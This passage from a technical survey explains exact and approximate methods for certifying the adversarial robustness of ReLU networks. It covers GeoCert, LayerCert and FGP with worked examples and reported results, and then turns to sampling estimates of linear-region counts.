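1. Find the region that contains u with one forward pass, and add each of its facets to the queue.
2. Pop the nearest facet.
3. If this facet lies on the decision boundary, stop and return its distance. The point of the facet nearest to u is the closest input at which another class ties with the predicted one.
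4. Otherwise, look at the region behind the facet. If the search hasn't entered it before, enter it and add its facets to the queue. Go back to step 2.

In step 4, flipping the one ReLU that defines the facet gives the new region's activation pattern, which determines its inequalities and affine map, so no search for the region is needed.

GeoCert queues decision boundaries in the same way as region boundaries. It keeps only the part of each region where the predicted class scores at least as high as every other class. If a decision hyperplane cuts through the region, the cut forms another flat side of the remaining part.

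The queue uses distances from u to the facets. Distances to the hyperplanes were enough for the region that contains u, but for a region farther away, a hyperplane can pass much closer to u than the facet that lies on it. For example, the top region of network A has a facet on the line x₁ = 1, but only where x₂ is at least 2. The l_2 distance from (0, 0) is 1 to the line and √5 ≈ 2.24 to the facet.

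The distance from u to a facet is the smallest norm of δ for which u + δ satisfies all the inequalities of the region, with equality for the ReLU that defines the facet. Finding it is a linear programme for the l_1 and l_∞ norms and a quadratic programme with linear constraints for the l_2 norm. Both can be solved in polynomial time. If no δ satisfies the constraints, that ReLU contributes no facet to the region.

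GeoCert works with the exact partition but constructs only the regions its search reaches. *FairProof* (2024) reuses the algorithm to certify a network's fairness, but describes it as first computing every region. The search doesn't need that step, which would usually take too much computation on a large network.

### Two searches on network A

The centre region has three facets, on the lines x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and x₁ = −4, at distances 1, 2 and 4 from (0, 0). The centre formula is zero only at x₁ = 4, which is outside the region, so there is no decision facet yet.

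GeoCert pops the facet at distance 1 and enters the right region, where the margin is 4.5 − 3x₁. It then adds two facets to the queue: a decision facet at x₁ = 1.5, at distance 1.5, and a facet on the line x₂ = 2 between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 1.5, at l_2 distance 2.24. The decision facet is now the nearest entry, so GeoCert pops it and returns 1.5, the true radius, after entering two of the six regions.

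The search is longer for the input (−6, 0), where the single-region certificate is 2 and the true radius is 6. The table shows this search in the l_2 norm.

| Popped distance | Region entered | Facets added, with distances |
|---|---|---|
| start | left | to centre 2, to top left 2 |
| 2 | centre | to top 2.83, to right 7 |
| 2 | top left | to top 2.83, decision facet 6 |
| 2.83 | top | decision facet 6.26, to top right 7.28 |
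| 2.83 | none, as the search has already entered both sides | none |
| 6 | none, as this is a decision facet | search returns 6 |

### Why the first decision facet is the nearest one

At any moment in the search, the queue holds every facet through which a path could leave the set of regions entered so far. Let v be the nearest input at which two classes tie. The line segment from u to v starts inside the set, so it must meet one of the facets in the queue. That facet is no farther from u than v is, so the smallest distance in the queue never exceeds the pointwise robustness.

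When the smallest entry is a decision facet, there is a tie at exactly that distance, so the pointwise robustness can't exceed that distance, and the two are equal.

For the same reason, a user can stop GeoCert early and still have a valid certificate. Each popped distance is a certified radius as soon as GeoCert pops it. Jordan and colleagues also prove that the popped distances never decrease, so the certified radius never shrinks as the search continues. For the input (−6, 0), stopping after the first pop certifies radius 2, and stopping after the fourth certifies 2.83. After the fourth pop, the user could already claim radius 6, the smallest distance left in the queue.

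For a yes-or-no question about a fixed radius r, the search stops as soon as the popped distance reaches r. A solver that tests one radius at a time gives less information than this search when it runs out of time. A timeout at radius 2, for example, proves nothing about radius 1.9. Jordan and colleagues point out that such solvers usually don't reuse work from one radius to the next.

### What the shared faces contribute

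The argument assumes that the queue contains every way out of the explored regions. This is easy to ensure for linear regions because they meet face to face, so a facet belongs to at most two of them. Once the search has entered both, the facet is no longer a way out. If the regions were arranged like bricks in a wall, one side could border two neighbours. After entering one of them, the search would have to split that side and keep only the part bordering the other in the queue.

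When regions overlap, the number of such cuts can become enormous. Jordan and colleagues give an example built from slabs, each the space between two parallel hyperplanes. Many thin slabs cross a first slab, each covering a strip of its flat sides, and together the strips leave many separate pieces of those sides exposed. The number of pieces can grow as fast as kⁿ⁻¹ for k slabs in n dimensions. By their formula, 51 slabs in 11 dimensions, which take only 102 inequalities to describe, can break each side of the first slab into more than 13 billion pieces, far too many for an algorithm to measure the distance to each one.

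They prove that when regions meet face to face, the boundary of their union has no more flat pieces than the total number of inequalities describing the regions. Each piece is an entire facet of exactly one region. The theorem also covers the part of the input space that receives the predicted class, because cutting every region with its decision hyperplanes leaves pieces that still meet face to face. It covers inputs limited to valid images too, since intersecting all the regions with the same box preserves this property.

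The guarantee limits the number of boundary pieces relative to the number of regions, but the number of regions can itself be exponential. This is consistent with the hardness results, which apply in the worst case to any method of exploring regions.

### Discarding facets with an upper bound

Most ReLUs don't need a convex programme. If an attack has found an adversarial example at distance U, the nearest tie is no farther than U, so facets beyond that distance can't affect the answer. If a ReLU's hyperplane doesn't meet the ball of radius U, neither does its facet, and checking this takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Bounds on the pre-activations can also show that a ReLU is stable on the whole ball, and so has no facet there in any region.

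Jordan and colleagues designed a quick attack for this purpose. It starts from several randomly altered copies of the input and takes gradient steps that increase the classifier's error. When a copy changes class, a binary search along the line back to u finds a point close to the decision boundary, using only forward passes. On network A, an attack that reached (2, 0) would set U to 2, and the binary search would reduce it to about 1.5. The ball then meets only one of the three lines around the centre region, x₁ = 1, so only one distance computation is needed instead of three.

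The search also lowers U as it goes. Whenever it adds a decision facet to the queue, the nearest point of that facet is a tie between classes, so its distance is a new upper bound. A weak attack makes GeoCert slower but can't make its answer wrong, provided the example the attack reports does change class.

### A potential that takes the margin into account

With distance alone as the guide, GeoCert has to enter every region that comes closer to u than the nearest tie, including regions where the network is very confident. A Lipschitz constant L can rule some of them out, because no tie lies within g(y)/L of a point y where the margin is g(y). Jordan and colleagues therefore sort the facets by a different quantity, the potential

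φ(y) = ‖y − u‖ + min_j g_j(y)/L_j,

where g_j is the margin over rival class j and L_j is an upper bound on the rate at which g_j can change. The potential of a facet is the smallest value of φ on it. On a decision facet one of the margins is zero, so the potential equals the ordinary distance.

The search stays exact because φ never decreases along a straight line away from u. Each unit of length adds one to the first term and lowers the second by at most one, since no margin can fall faster than its L_j. The earlier argument about the line from u to v therefore holds with potentials in place of distances, and each popped potential is a certified radius.

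At u the first term is zero, so the search starts from the ordinary Lipschitz certificate rather than a radius of zero. On network A the largest gradient has length √10, and the starting certificate at (0, 0) is 0.63, as in the previous section. The facet on x₁ = 1 has margin 1.5 and potential 1 + 1.5/√10 ≈ 1.47. Popping it proves a radius of 1.47, compared with 1 using distance alone. The next pop is the decision facet at 1.5.

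For the input (−3, 0), a search by potential also enters one region fewer than a search by distance. The nearest tie is (1.5, 0), at l_2 distance 4.5. The top right region is 4.47 from the input at its closest point, so a search by distance enters all six regions of network A. The facets that lead into the top right region have potentials of at least 4.92, so a search by potential pops the decision facet at 4.5 first and never enters that region.

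Each L_j must be a true upper bound. Using the slope of the centre region, 0.5, as the Lipschitz constant of the whole network would make the potential at (0, 0) equal to 2/0.5 = 4, and the search would report a certified radius of 4 before popping any facets. It would then find the decision facet at 1.5, a lower potential than one it had already popped, which can't happen with correct bounds. In a larger network, popping facets in the wrong order could also make the search return a decision facet that isn't the nearest.

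Jordan and colleagues take their bounds from Fast-Lip, an existing method for computing a Lipschitz bound and the resulting certified radius with about as much computation as eight forward passes. Overestimating L_j only makes the search enter extra regions. With several rival classes, the potential is the minimum of several functions and is no longer convex, so each facet needs one convex programme per rival. Jordan and colleagues reduce this work by assigning a potential to each region instead of each facet, which leaves one optimisation per rival and a less demanding check of whether each facet exists.

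The next table shows how many regions GeoCert explored before finding the exact answer, averaged over 50 MNIST images. The two-class networks distinguish the digits 1 and 7.

| Network | Sorted by distance | Sorted by Lipschitz potential |
|---|---|---|
| 70 ReLUs, two classes | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 40 ReLUs, two classes | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| 70 ReLUs, ten classes | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 40 ReLUs, ten classes | 90.3 | 27.5 |

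The saving was largest where there was most to save. In the smallest case it amounted to less than one region per image.

### Exact answers on small networks

The main experiment used the two-class networks, one with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 ReLUs and the other with two layers of 20. Training penalised the absolute size of the weights. Jordan and colleagues ran GeoCert, a mixed-integer programming solver and Fast-Lip on 128 images and let each method finish.

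| Network and norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact radius | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ReLUs, l_∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.30 s | 0.95 s |
| 40 ReLUs, l_∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.03 s | 0.69 s |
| 70 ReLUs, l_2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.79 s | 4.03 s |
| 40 ReLUs, l_2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.85 s | 5.83 s |

GeoCert and the mixed-integer solver are both exact, so they returned the same average radii. These radii were about 40% larger than Fast-Lip's in the l_∞ norm and about 20% larger in the l_2 norm, but Fast-Lip took only about a hundredth of a second. GeoCert took 1.2 to 5.9 times as long as the mixed-integer solver across all four cases, so these results give no reason to prefer it when an exact answer is needed and there is time to compute one.

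The exact answers were again a useful check on attacks. On the images Jordan and colleagues compared, the smallest change GeoCert found had an l_2 norm that was on average 31.6% lower than that of the change found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### The 300-second comparison

The main argument for GeoCert is that it can certify a radius even when it is stopped before finishing. Jordan and colleagues trained a two-class network with three layers of 20 ReLUs and allowed 300 seconds per image, too little for either exact method to finish. They list the certified radii for five randomly chosen images, apparently in the l_2 norm.

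| Image | Mixed-integer solver | Fast-Lip | GeoCert | GeoCert's gain over Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.782 | 2.251 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.319 | 1.356 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.501 | 1.620 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.975 | 2.499 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.871 | 2.402 | 28% |

GeoCert has the largest radius in every row. However, the mixed-integer solver could return only the radii it tested: 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. If the true radius of image 1 is 2.3, a perfect solver limited to these values would have returned 2.0, less than GeoCert's 2.251. To exceed GeoCert on that image, it would have had to prove a radius of 4, which is probably larger than the true radius, given that the exact averages in the previous experiment were about 1.6. On images 2 and 3, the solver also returned smaller radii than Fast-Lip.

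Mixed-integer programming doesn't require the grid. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the source of the competing method, formulates the search for the smallest adversarial change as a direct minimisation, and the software's documentation, MIPVerify's *Single Image*, describes a function that finds the closest adversarial example to an image. The solver also returned averages such as 0.191 in the first experiment. Mixed-integer solvers generally maintain a proven lower bound on the minimum while they run, so the solver could probably have reported a value between the grid points at 300 seconds, though it is unclear how good that value would have been. A finer grid might not have closed the gap either, since a radius doesn't count if the solver can't settle it in time.

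The comparison with Fast-Lip doesn't have this problem. On a network of only 60 ReLUs, GeoCert started from Fast-Lip's radius and raised it by 3% to 28% in five minutes. That is a real gain on three of the five images and a small one on image 2. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2019) called the work significant as a new approach, but judged that the results did not yet address scalability and were only a small improvement over the baselines.

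### What makes the search expensive

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, bound the running time of such a search by a constant times the number of regions times the time to solve one convex programme. When distance guides the search, the regions counted are those that intersect the ball of the true radius around the input. Each region can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs. Each facet that the upper bound doesn't eliminate needs its own programme, with one variable per pixel and up to one inequality per ReLU.

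The number of regions is hard to predict from the size of the network. The 40-ReLU network above has more regions near the data than the 70-ReLU network, which is consistent with the smaller network's longer running times. For the 70-ReLU network, Jordan and colleagues enlarged the l_∞ ball around several images until it contained every valid image, and reported a loose upper limit of 73 on the regions a search could encounter. Seventy ReLUs have 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, conceivable patterns. At the average radius of 0.19, the search encountered about six regions. They take these low counts as a sign that trained networks are far from the worst case, although a network this small, trained with a penalty on its weights, is a favourable example.

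Lim and colleagues reran GeoCert on twelve networks that distinguish 1s from 7s and counted the linear programmes it solved to compute the robustness radius in the l_∞ norm. Each run ended when GeoCert had found the exact radius, certified a radius of 0.3 or run for half an hour. They also tested their own algorithm, LayerCert. The table shows the averages over 100 images for four of the networks.

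| Hidden layers | ReLUs | GeoCert, distance | GeoCert, Lipschitz | LayerCert | LayerCert with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 60 | 3,298 | 1,055 | 1,618 | 613 |
| 4 of 30 | 120 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 of 50 | 100 | 1,740 | 507 | 1,620 | 378 |
| 4 of 50 | 200 | 815 | 510 | 826 | 422 |

The network with 60 ReLUs needed about 180 times as many programmes as the one with 120. Some runs reached the time limit before finishing, so some of the larger counts are probably too low. The Lipschitz potential reduced the count on all twelve networks, but the search took slightly longer on two of them, presumably because each step required more computation.

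LayerCert reduces computation by using the order of the layers. The hyperplanes of the first layer divide the input space into coarse regions, the second layer divides each of these, and so on. GeoCert treats the final regions as one collection and measures the distance to every facet of every region it enters. LayerCert also puts coarse regions in the queue. When it takes one from the queue, it measures the distances to the neighbouring coarse regions of the same layer, then moves down to the finer region that contains the nearest point. The distance to that finer region is the same as to the coarse region, so it doesn't need to be computed again. The optimisation problems for early layers also have fewer inequalities, since they leave out the later ReLUs.

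LayerCert also avoids repeated distance calculations, even in network A. Starting from (0, 0), one can enter the top right region through the right or top region. GeoCert may compute the distance to both facets, although the nearest point on each is the corner (1, 2), at distance 2.24. Lim and colleagues prove that the distances always match in this way within a layer when the region one comes from is nearer than the one being entered, so LayerCert measures the distance to each region once. They also show that LayerCert enters the same final regions as GeoCert and that, barring exact ties in distance, each of its programmes corresponds to a different GeoCert programme with at least the same inequalities.

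LayerCert can also discard many final regions at once by dropping a coarse region when a quick bound shows that it contains no tie within distance U of the input. It also uses a linear function that never exceeds the margin on the ball of radius U. Ties can occur only where this function is zero or negative, so the search can start at the nearest point of that half-space and ignore facets outside it. The last column of the table shows results with both techniques. Even without them, LayerCert was faster than either form of GeoCert on all twelve networks. However, the largest network had 200 ReLUs, and on several networks the search still had to solve hundreds of convex programmes for a typical image.

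## Replacing exact region boundaries with hyperplane distances

GeoCert and LayerCert compute the distance to a facet by solving a convex programme. The distance to the hyperplane that contains the facet takes only a dot product and a division, and it never exceeds the distance to the facet. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Leino and colleagues, 2020) presents FGP, a search method that uses the hyperplane distance. FGP takes an input u and a fixed radius r and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown".

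### The search

1. Run the network on u. For its activation pattern, compute every ReLU hyperplane and every decision hyperplane, and put those within r of u in a queue.
2. If the queue is empty, return "robust". Otherwise remove a hyperplane from it.
3. If it is a ReLU hyperplane, flip that ReLU. If the search hasn't visited the resulting pattern before, compute the hyperplanes for this pattern and queue those within r. Go back to step 2.
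4. If it is a decision hyperplane, find the point p on it that is nearest to u and run the network on p. If p receives another class or a tie, return "not robust" with p as the witness. If p keeps the class of u, return "unknown".

None of these steps needs a solver. A graphics processor can compute many hyperplanes at once, and removing 10 to 100 of them from the queue together made the search up to twice as fast on large examples. Using dot products instead of convex programmes also avoids solver failures. In their experiments with LayerCert, Lim and colleagues kept two backup solvers because the main one occasionally failed.

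On network A at (0, 0) with r = 1.4, the only hyperplane of the centre region within the radius is x₁ = 1. FGP flips the second ReLU and gets the formula of the right region, 4.5 − 3x₁. The decision hyperplane of this region, x₁ = 1.5, is outside the radius, so it does not enter the queue. The line x₁ = 1 enters the queue again but leads back to the centre region, so the queue empties and FGP returns "robust". With r = 1.6, the decision hyperplane enters the queue. Its nearest point to the input is (1.5, 0), where g is zero, so FGP returns "not robust". The ball also contains (1.55, 0), where the margin is −0.15 and the network predicts the other class.

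### Why "robust" is a proof

Like the proof for GeoCert, this proof follows a straight line from u. Here, the line ends at an adversarial example v within distance r of u. Wherthe line crosses a facet, the hyperplane containing that facet is also within r of u, so FGP queues it. FGP therefore visits the regions along the line one after another, unless it stops earlier with a different answer.

At some point on the line, the predicted class ties with another class. That point lies on a decision hyperplane of the region containing it, and this hyperplane is also within distance r. FGP adds the hyperplane to its queue. Removing a decision hyperplane from the queue always ends the search with "not robust" or "unknown", so FGP can't return "robust" if v exists.

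Fromherz and colleagues assume in their proof that the line crosses one ReLU boundary at a time. The line could also pass through a corner, where the pre-activations of several ReLUs are zero at once. These pre-activations stay zero at the corner whether those ReLUs are treated as active or inactive, so all the corresponding hyperplanes pass through the corner and FGP can flip the ReLUs one by one.

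Using the hyperplane distance can add visits to the search but never removes a region that the proof needs. A hyperplane may come within distance r when the facet on it does not, or when the region has no facet on it. FGP then visits a region outside the ball or an activation pattern that no input produces. These extra visits take time and can lead FGP to return "unknown".

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a similar search but solve a linear programme for each flipped pattern to check that some input in the searched area has it, and discard the pattern if none does. Their search visits fewer patterns but has to call a solver for each candidate.

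### When the answer is "unknown"

The decision hyperplane in step 4 comes from the affine map of one region. If its nearest point p keeps the original class, p must lie outside that region, where the map doesn't apply. Another point of the hyperplane might still lie inside both the region and the ball. Ruling this out requires considering all of the region's inequalities together, the computation FGP was designed to avoid.

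FGP never returns "unknown" on Network A, because the margin g is the smallest of the network's eight affine formulas everywhere, so wherever one of them is zero, the true margin is zero or negative. But suppose the second output weight is +2.5 instead of −2.5. The formula in the right region becomes 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 1.5 throughout that region, and the pointwise robustness at (0, 0) rises to about 3.64. With r = 1.1, FGP crosses x₁ = 1 and finds the decision hyperplane x₁ = 0.25, at a distance of 0.25. The projection (0.25, 0) is in the centre region, where the margin is 1.875, so FGP returns "unknown" even though the pointwise robustness is more than three times r.

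Fromherz and colleagues offer two remedies, both off by default. The first records the inconclusive hyperplane and continues through the queue, because the search may still find a real adversarial example. If it finds none, the answer remains "unknown". The second makes the method complete but slower by passing the region's inequalities and the decision hyperplane to a solver. In the altered network, no point satisfies both x₁ = 0.25 and x₁ ≥ 1, so the solver would rule out the hyperplane and FGP could then go on to return "robust".

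FGP also returns "unknown" if p has a different class but has pixel values outside the allowed range, since a valid adversarial example may or may not exist nearby.

### Computing a certified radius

A variant of FGP returns a certified radius up to r instead of a yes-or-no answer. It sorts the queue by distance and keeps a bound that starts at zero. Whenever it removes a hyperplane farther away than the bound, it raises the bound to that distance. It stops at the first decision hyperplane and returns the bound, or returns r if the queue empties.

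The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every step. The invariant is that the search has visited every region that comes closer to u than the bound, that no adversarial example is closer to u than the bound, and that the bound doesn't exceed r.

On network A at (0, 0) with r = 5, the variant removes x₁ = 1 from the queue and raises the bound to 1. The next new hyperplane, x₁ = 1.5, is a decision hyperplane, so the variant returns 1.5. This value is exact because the projection of (0, 0) onto that hyperplane is a real tie. On the altered network, the variant again raises the bound to 1, then removes the decision hyperplane at distance 0.25 and returns 1. The bound can safely stay at 1 because the hyperplane of any real tie closer than 1 would have left the queue earlier. In GeoCert's search, the distances never decrease from one removal to the next.

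When checking a fixed radius, FGP removes decision hyperplanes first, which lets it reach an answer sooner. Using this order in the variant would be unsound, because on network A the variant would start with the centre region's decision hyperplane and return 4.

### How far the distances are off

Fromherz and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the angle between them is typically within a few degrees of 90°. Moving from u straight towards one hyperplane therefore hardly changes the distances to the others, so the end point probably lies on a facet of u's region. Trained weights aren't random, so this is only a heuristic, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

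The argument works less well for regions farther out. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has ten mutually perpendicular ReLU hyperplanes, each 0.2 from u, and r is 0.25. A region behind one hyperplane is 0.2 away, but a region behind two is 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28 away, outside the ball. An exact search would therefore visit 11 regions. FGP finds the same ten hyperplanes within the radius from every pattern, so it visits all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns unless a decision hyperplane stops it. With twenty hyperplanes, it could visit over a million patterns, compared with 21 regions for an exact search.

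Each visit takes little computation, but the growth in the number of visits can outweigh this saving. Xu and colleagues give a worst-case computation with the same exponent for their own search on one hidden layer. It scales as 2 to the power of the number of hyperplanes that cut the searched area. Their linear programmes often keep the actual number of visits lower.

### Speed on small networks

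In the version of their paper published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2021, Fromherz and colleagues tested 100 images per data set at an l_2 radius of 0.25, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. On an MNIST network with three layers of 20 ReLUs, the median time was 0.012 seconds for FGP, 10.99 for GeoCert and 97.02 for mixed-integer programming. When the width doubled to 40 ReLUs per layer, FGP timed out on 37 images, GeoCert on 73 and mixed-integer programming on all 100.

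These conditions were favourable because the networks had gone through adversarial training at an l_2 radius of 2.5, ten times the radius tested. Fromherz and colleagues chose that training radius so that more of the images would be provably robust.

The 2020 version reports an earlier round of the same comparison, with a time limit of 60 seconds, or 20 seconds for the two-class networks. The next table gives the results per 100 images.

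| Data and hidden layers | FGP median time | Robust | Not robust | Unknown | FGP timeouts | GeoCert median time | GeoCert timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7, 10-50-10 | 0.020 s | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 s | 1 |
| MNIST 1 and 7, 2 of 20 | 0.015 s | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.463 s | 1 |
| MNIST, 3 of 20 | 0.029 s | 87 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.839 s | 26 |
| MNIST, 3 of 40 | 3.111 s | 50 | 7 | 16 | 27 | over 60 s | 75 |
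| Fashion-MNIST, 3 of 20 | 0.035 s | 89 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5.916 s | 8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 of 40 | 1.528 s | 65 | 3 | 9 | 23 | over 60 s | 100 |

FGP was about 30 to 170 times faster than GeoCert where GeoCert's median runtime is known. Part of this gap may come from hardware, since FGP used a graphics processor and the convex solvers presumably didn't.

When the search continued through the full queue after an inconclusive projection, the number of unknown answers on the four ten-class networks fell from 6, 16, 7 and 9 to 2, 6, 2 and 1. Most of these images had real adversarial examples. On the two wider networks, the median time roughly doubled and timeouts rose to 30 and 27. At 120 ReLUs, timeouts were therefore a much bigger problem than inconclusive projections.

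The same experiment included Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex solver. Marabou handles the l_∞ norm but not l_2, so it was tested on the largest l_∞ ball that fits inside the l_2 ball. The radius of that l_∞ ball is 0.25/√784 ≈ 0.009. On the wider MNIST network, Marabou's median time was 4.3 seconds, slower than FGP's 3.1, but it settled all 100 images while FGP timed out on 27. Marabou had an easier task because its ball is far smaller, so the results don't show which method would do better on the same problem.

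### Networks trained to have fewer nearby boundaries

FGP's running time depends heavily on how many ReLU hyperplanes pass near the input, and MMR training pushes these away from the data. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with three layers of 40 units, the full-queue search had a median time of 6.2 seconds and timed out on 30 images. With MMR training, the median fell to 0.064 seconds and no image timed out. On an MMR-trained network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs, FGP settled 99 of 100 images, with a median time of 0.29 seconds. GeoCert was also faster on the MMR-trained networks, but still about a hundred times slower than FGP.

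On Fashion-MNIST, MMR made the network with three layers of 20 units easier to check but apparently less robust at the tested radius. The number of images proved robust fell from 89 with adversarial training to 60 with MMR, and the number with a proven adversarial example rose from 9 to 31.

For the published version, Fromherz and colleagues also trained networks with the ReLU-stability penalty. The penalty helps FGP less directly than it helps a mixed-integer solver. A stable ReLU has no facet inside the ball, but in a deeper layer its hyperplane can still pass through the ball when extended beyond its own region, and FGP would then flip the ReLU needlessly.

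### Certified radii on larger networks

Exact searches were infeasible on Fashion-MNIST networks with thousands of ReLUs, so Fromherz and colleagues compared the certified-radius variant with FastLin, a fast relaxation method. They ran FGP for 60 seconds on each of 100 images. The last column shows the median ratio of FastLin's radius to FGP's on the same image.

| Hidden layers | FGP mean radius | FastLin mean radius | Median ratio |
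|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 500 | 0.124 | 0.078 | 0.329 |
| 5 of 500 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.693 |
| 3 of 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.035 |

FGP's average radius was larger than FastLin's on all three networks, but FastLin was much faster. FGP's first bound is the single-region certificate, so not all of the advantage came from the search. All three averages are well below 0.25, the radius used in the tests on small networks.

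FGP found the exact pointwise robustness for only four of the 300 images, three on the first network and one on the last. FastLin certified between 4% and 15% of the true distance for the three images on the first network, and only 0.8% for the one on the last. FGP can therefore give useful lower bounds on networks of this size, but it rarely finds their exact robustness.

### Other norms and later uses

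Changing the norm only changes the distance and projection formulas, so the search and its proof still apply. In the l_∞ norm, however, FGP had a smaller speed advantage over constraint solvers and returned "unknown" more often. Fromherz and colleagues suspect that solvers do better in this norm because the objective is linear, and that hyperplane distances approximate facet distances less well than in the l_2 norm.

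Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, apply the same geometry to explanations of predictions. The gradient at an input is perpendicular to a decision hyperplane of its region, but that hyperplane may not be part of the real decision boundary near the input, so they use the gradient at the closest adversarial example instead. Finding that example exactly is NP-hard, so they search with a combination of attacks rather than FGP and have no proof that the example they find is the closest. On ImageNet photographs, the reported l_2 difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained to resist l_2 changes of size 3.

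## Estimating the partition by sampling, and what sampling misses

GeoCert, LayerCert and FGP construct only the regions around one input. Some researchers instead want to describe the whole partition, for instance how many regions a network has or how dense their boundaries are near the training data. Listing every region usually takes too long, so they run the network on many inputs and record the activation patterns that appear. Every recorded pattern belongs to a real region, because an input produced it, so the number of distinct patterns is a lower bound on the number of regions.

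### Counting activation patterns

The simplest way to estimate the number of regions is to sample inputs from a box, either at random or on a grid, and count the distinct activation patterns. Researchers mainly use these counts to measure expressivity, or how complicated a function the network can represent, because a function with more regions can bend in more places. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, also mention their use in architecture search, the automated choice of a network's design.

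Counts from different papers may not be comparable because definitions of a linear region vary. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) identifies six common ones. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) distinguish sets of inputs that share an activation pattern from sets on which the network computes one linear function. Two patterns can give the same function, so there are at least as many sets of the first kind as of the second, although the two numbers are close for most weights.

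*On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) estimates the number of regions by computing the network's gradient at each point of a grid, adding up its coordinates and counting the distinct sums. This works on network A because its six regions have six different sums. If the third output weight were −2.5 instead of −1, the gradients in the right and top regions would be (−3, 0) and (−0.5, −2.5). Both add up to −3, so the method would count five regions however fine the grid. Tseran and Montúfar acknowledge that the method can miss small regions and merge those with equal gradient values, but they found that with many grid points the result was not far from the exact count.

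Lee and colleagues argue that counting regions over the whole input space ignores where the data lie, so they count only regions that contain data points. If neighbouring regions with the same affine map count as one, the number of distinct activation patterns among the data points is an upper bound on this count, and the number of distinct derivatives is a lower bound.

Random inputs are more likely to fall in large regions than in small ones. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, avoid this bias by sampling activation patterns instead of inputs. They describe the network as a mixed-integer programme and add random hash constraints, each of which keeps roughly half of the patterns. If some pattern still satisfies many such constraints, the network probably has very many patterns. This gives a lower bound that holds with a stated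 probability and counts every region equally, whatever its size. The method still needs a solver, but it was much faster than exact counting and gave values of a similar order of magnitude.

### Crossings along a line

A second estimator counts the boundaries that a line segment crosses, often a segment between two data points. The segment from u to v consists of the points u + t(v − u) for t between 0 and 1. Within one region, every pre-activation is an affine function of t, so the estimator finds the next crossing by solving one linear equation per ReLU and taking the smallest solution beyond the current t. It then flips that ReLU and continues with the next region's formulas. The count is exact for the segment and needs no solver.

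On network A, the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 3) crosses x₁ = 1 at t = 1/2 and x₂ = 2 at t = 2/3. It passes through the centre, right and top right regions and gives no information about the other three.

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists several uses of such counts, including one that follows a reinforcement-learning system from each state to the next. The counts measure how often the network's formula changes along the inputs it receives, but not how much it changes. In network A, crossing x₁ = −4 changes the slope by 0.5 and crossing x₁ = 1 changes it by 2.5, but each counts as one crossing. Gamba and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, found that neighbouring regions in large trained networks can become increasingly similar, and concluded that density estimates that weigh all regions equally are a fragile measure of such a network's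 complexity.

### Boundaries near a point

The third estimator, local complexity, measures how many region boundaries pass near an input. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) developed it in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* to track networks during training.

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to each other, and take the two points at distance r from the input along each direction. These 2P points are the corners of a small neighbourhood.
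2. Run all the corners through the first layer and count the ReLUs that are on at some corners and off at others.
3. Pass the corners' outputs to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts over all layers.

A ReLU's pre-activation is continuous, so a ReLU that is on at one corner and off at another must switch somewhere between them. Each counted boundary therefore exists. In the first layer, the count also includes every boundary that crosses the neighbourhood spanned by the corners. In later layers, boundaries can bend, so one can enter and leave that neighbourhood without separating any corners, and the count misses it.

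Humayun and colleagues usually set P to 25 and r to 0.005. They found that layers of a convolutional network distorted the neighbourhood only slightly for r up to 0.014, but at larger radii the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth. They compared the estimate with exact region counts at 20 stages of training of a small MNIST network, and both curves fell, rose and fell again. This supports using the estimate to follow trends in the number of regions, but not to determine the number itself.

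It is much less suitable for finding the nearest boundary. Take network A at (0, 0) with r = 1.2. If the directions are the coordinate axes, one corner is (1.2, 0), which is beyond the line x₁ = 1, so the count is 1. Turning the directions by 45° moves the corners to about (±0.85, ±0.85), and the count becomes 0, although the line is still at distance 1.

With many inputs, nearly every random choice of directions resembles the second case. In 784 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the perpendicular of a given hyperplane is typically about 1/28, so moving 0.005 along that direction brings the point only about 0.0002 closer to the hyperplane. Lee and colleagues measured a median d_B of 0.0006 on an ordinary MNIST network. At that distance, 25 random directions would detect a flat boundary only about 2% of the time. A count of zero is therefore no evidence that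 d_B is at least r.

Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead prove an upper bound on the count in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*. At most 2^C regions intersect a ball around an input, where C is apparently the number of ReLUs that may switch inside the ball. When C is zero, the ball lies in a single region.

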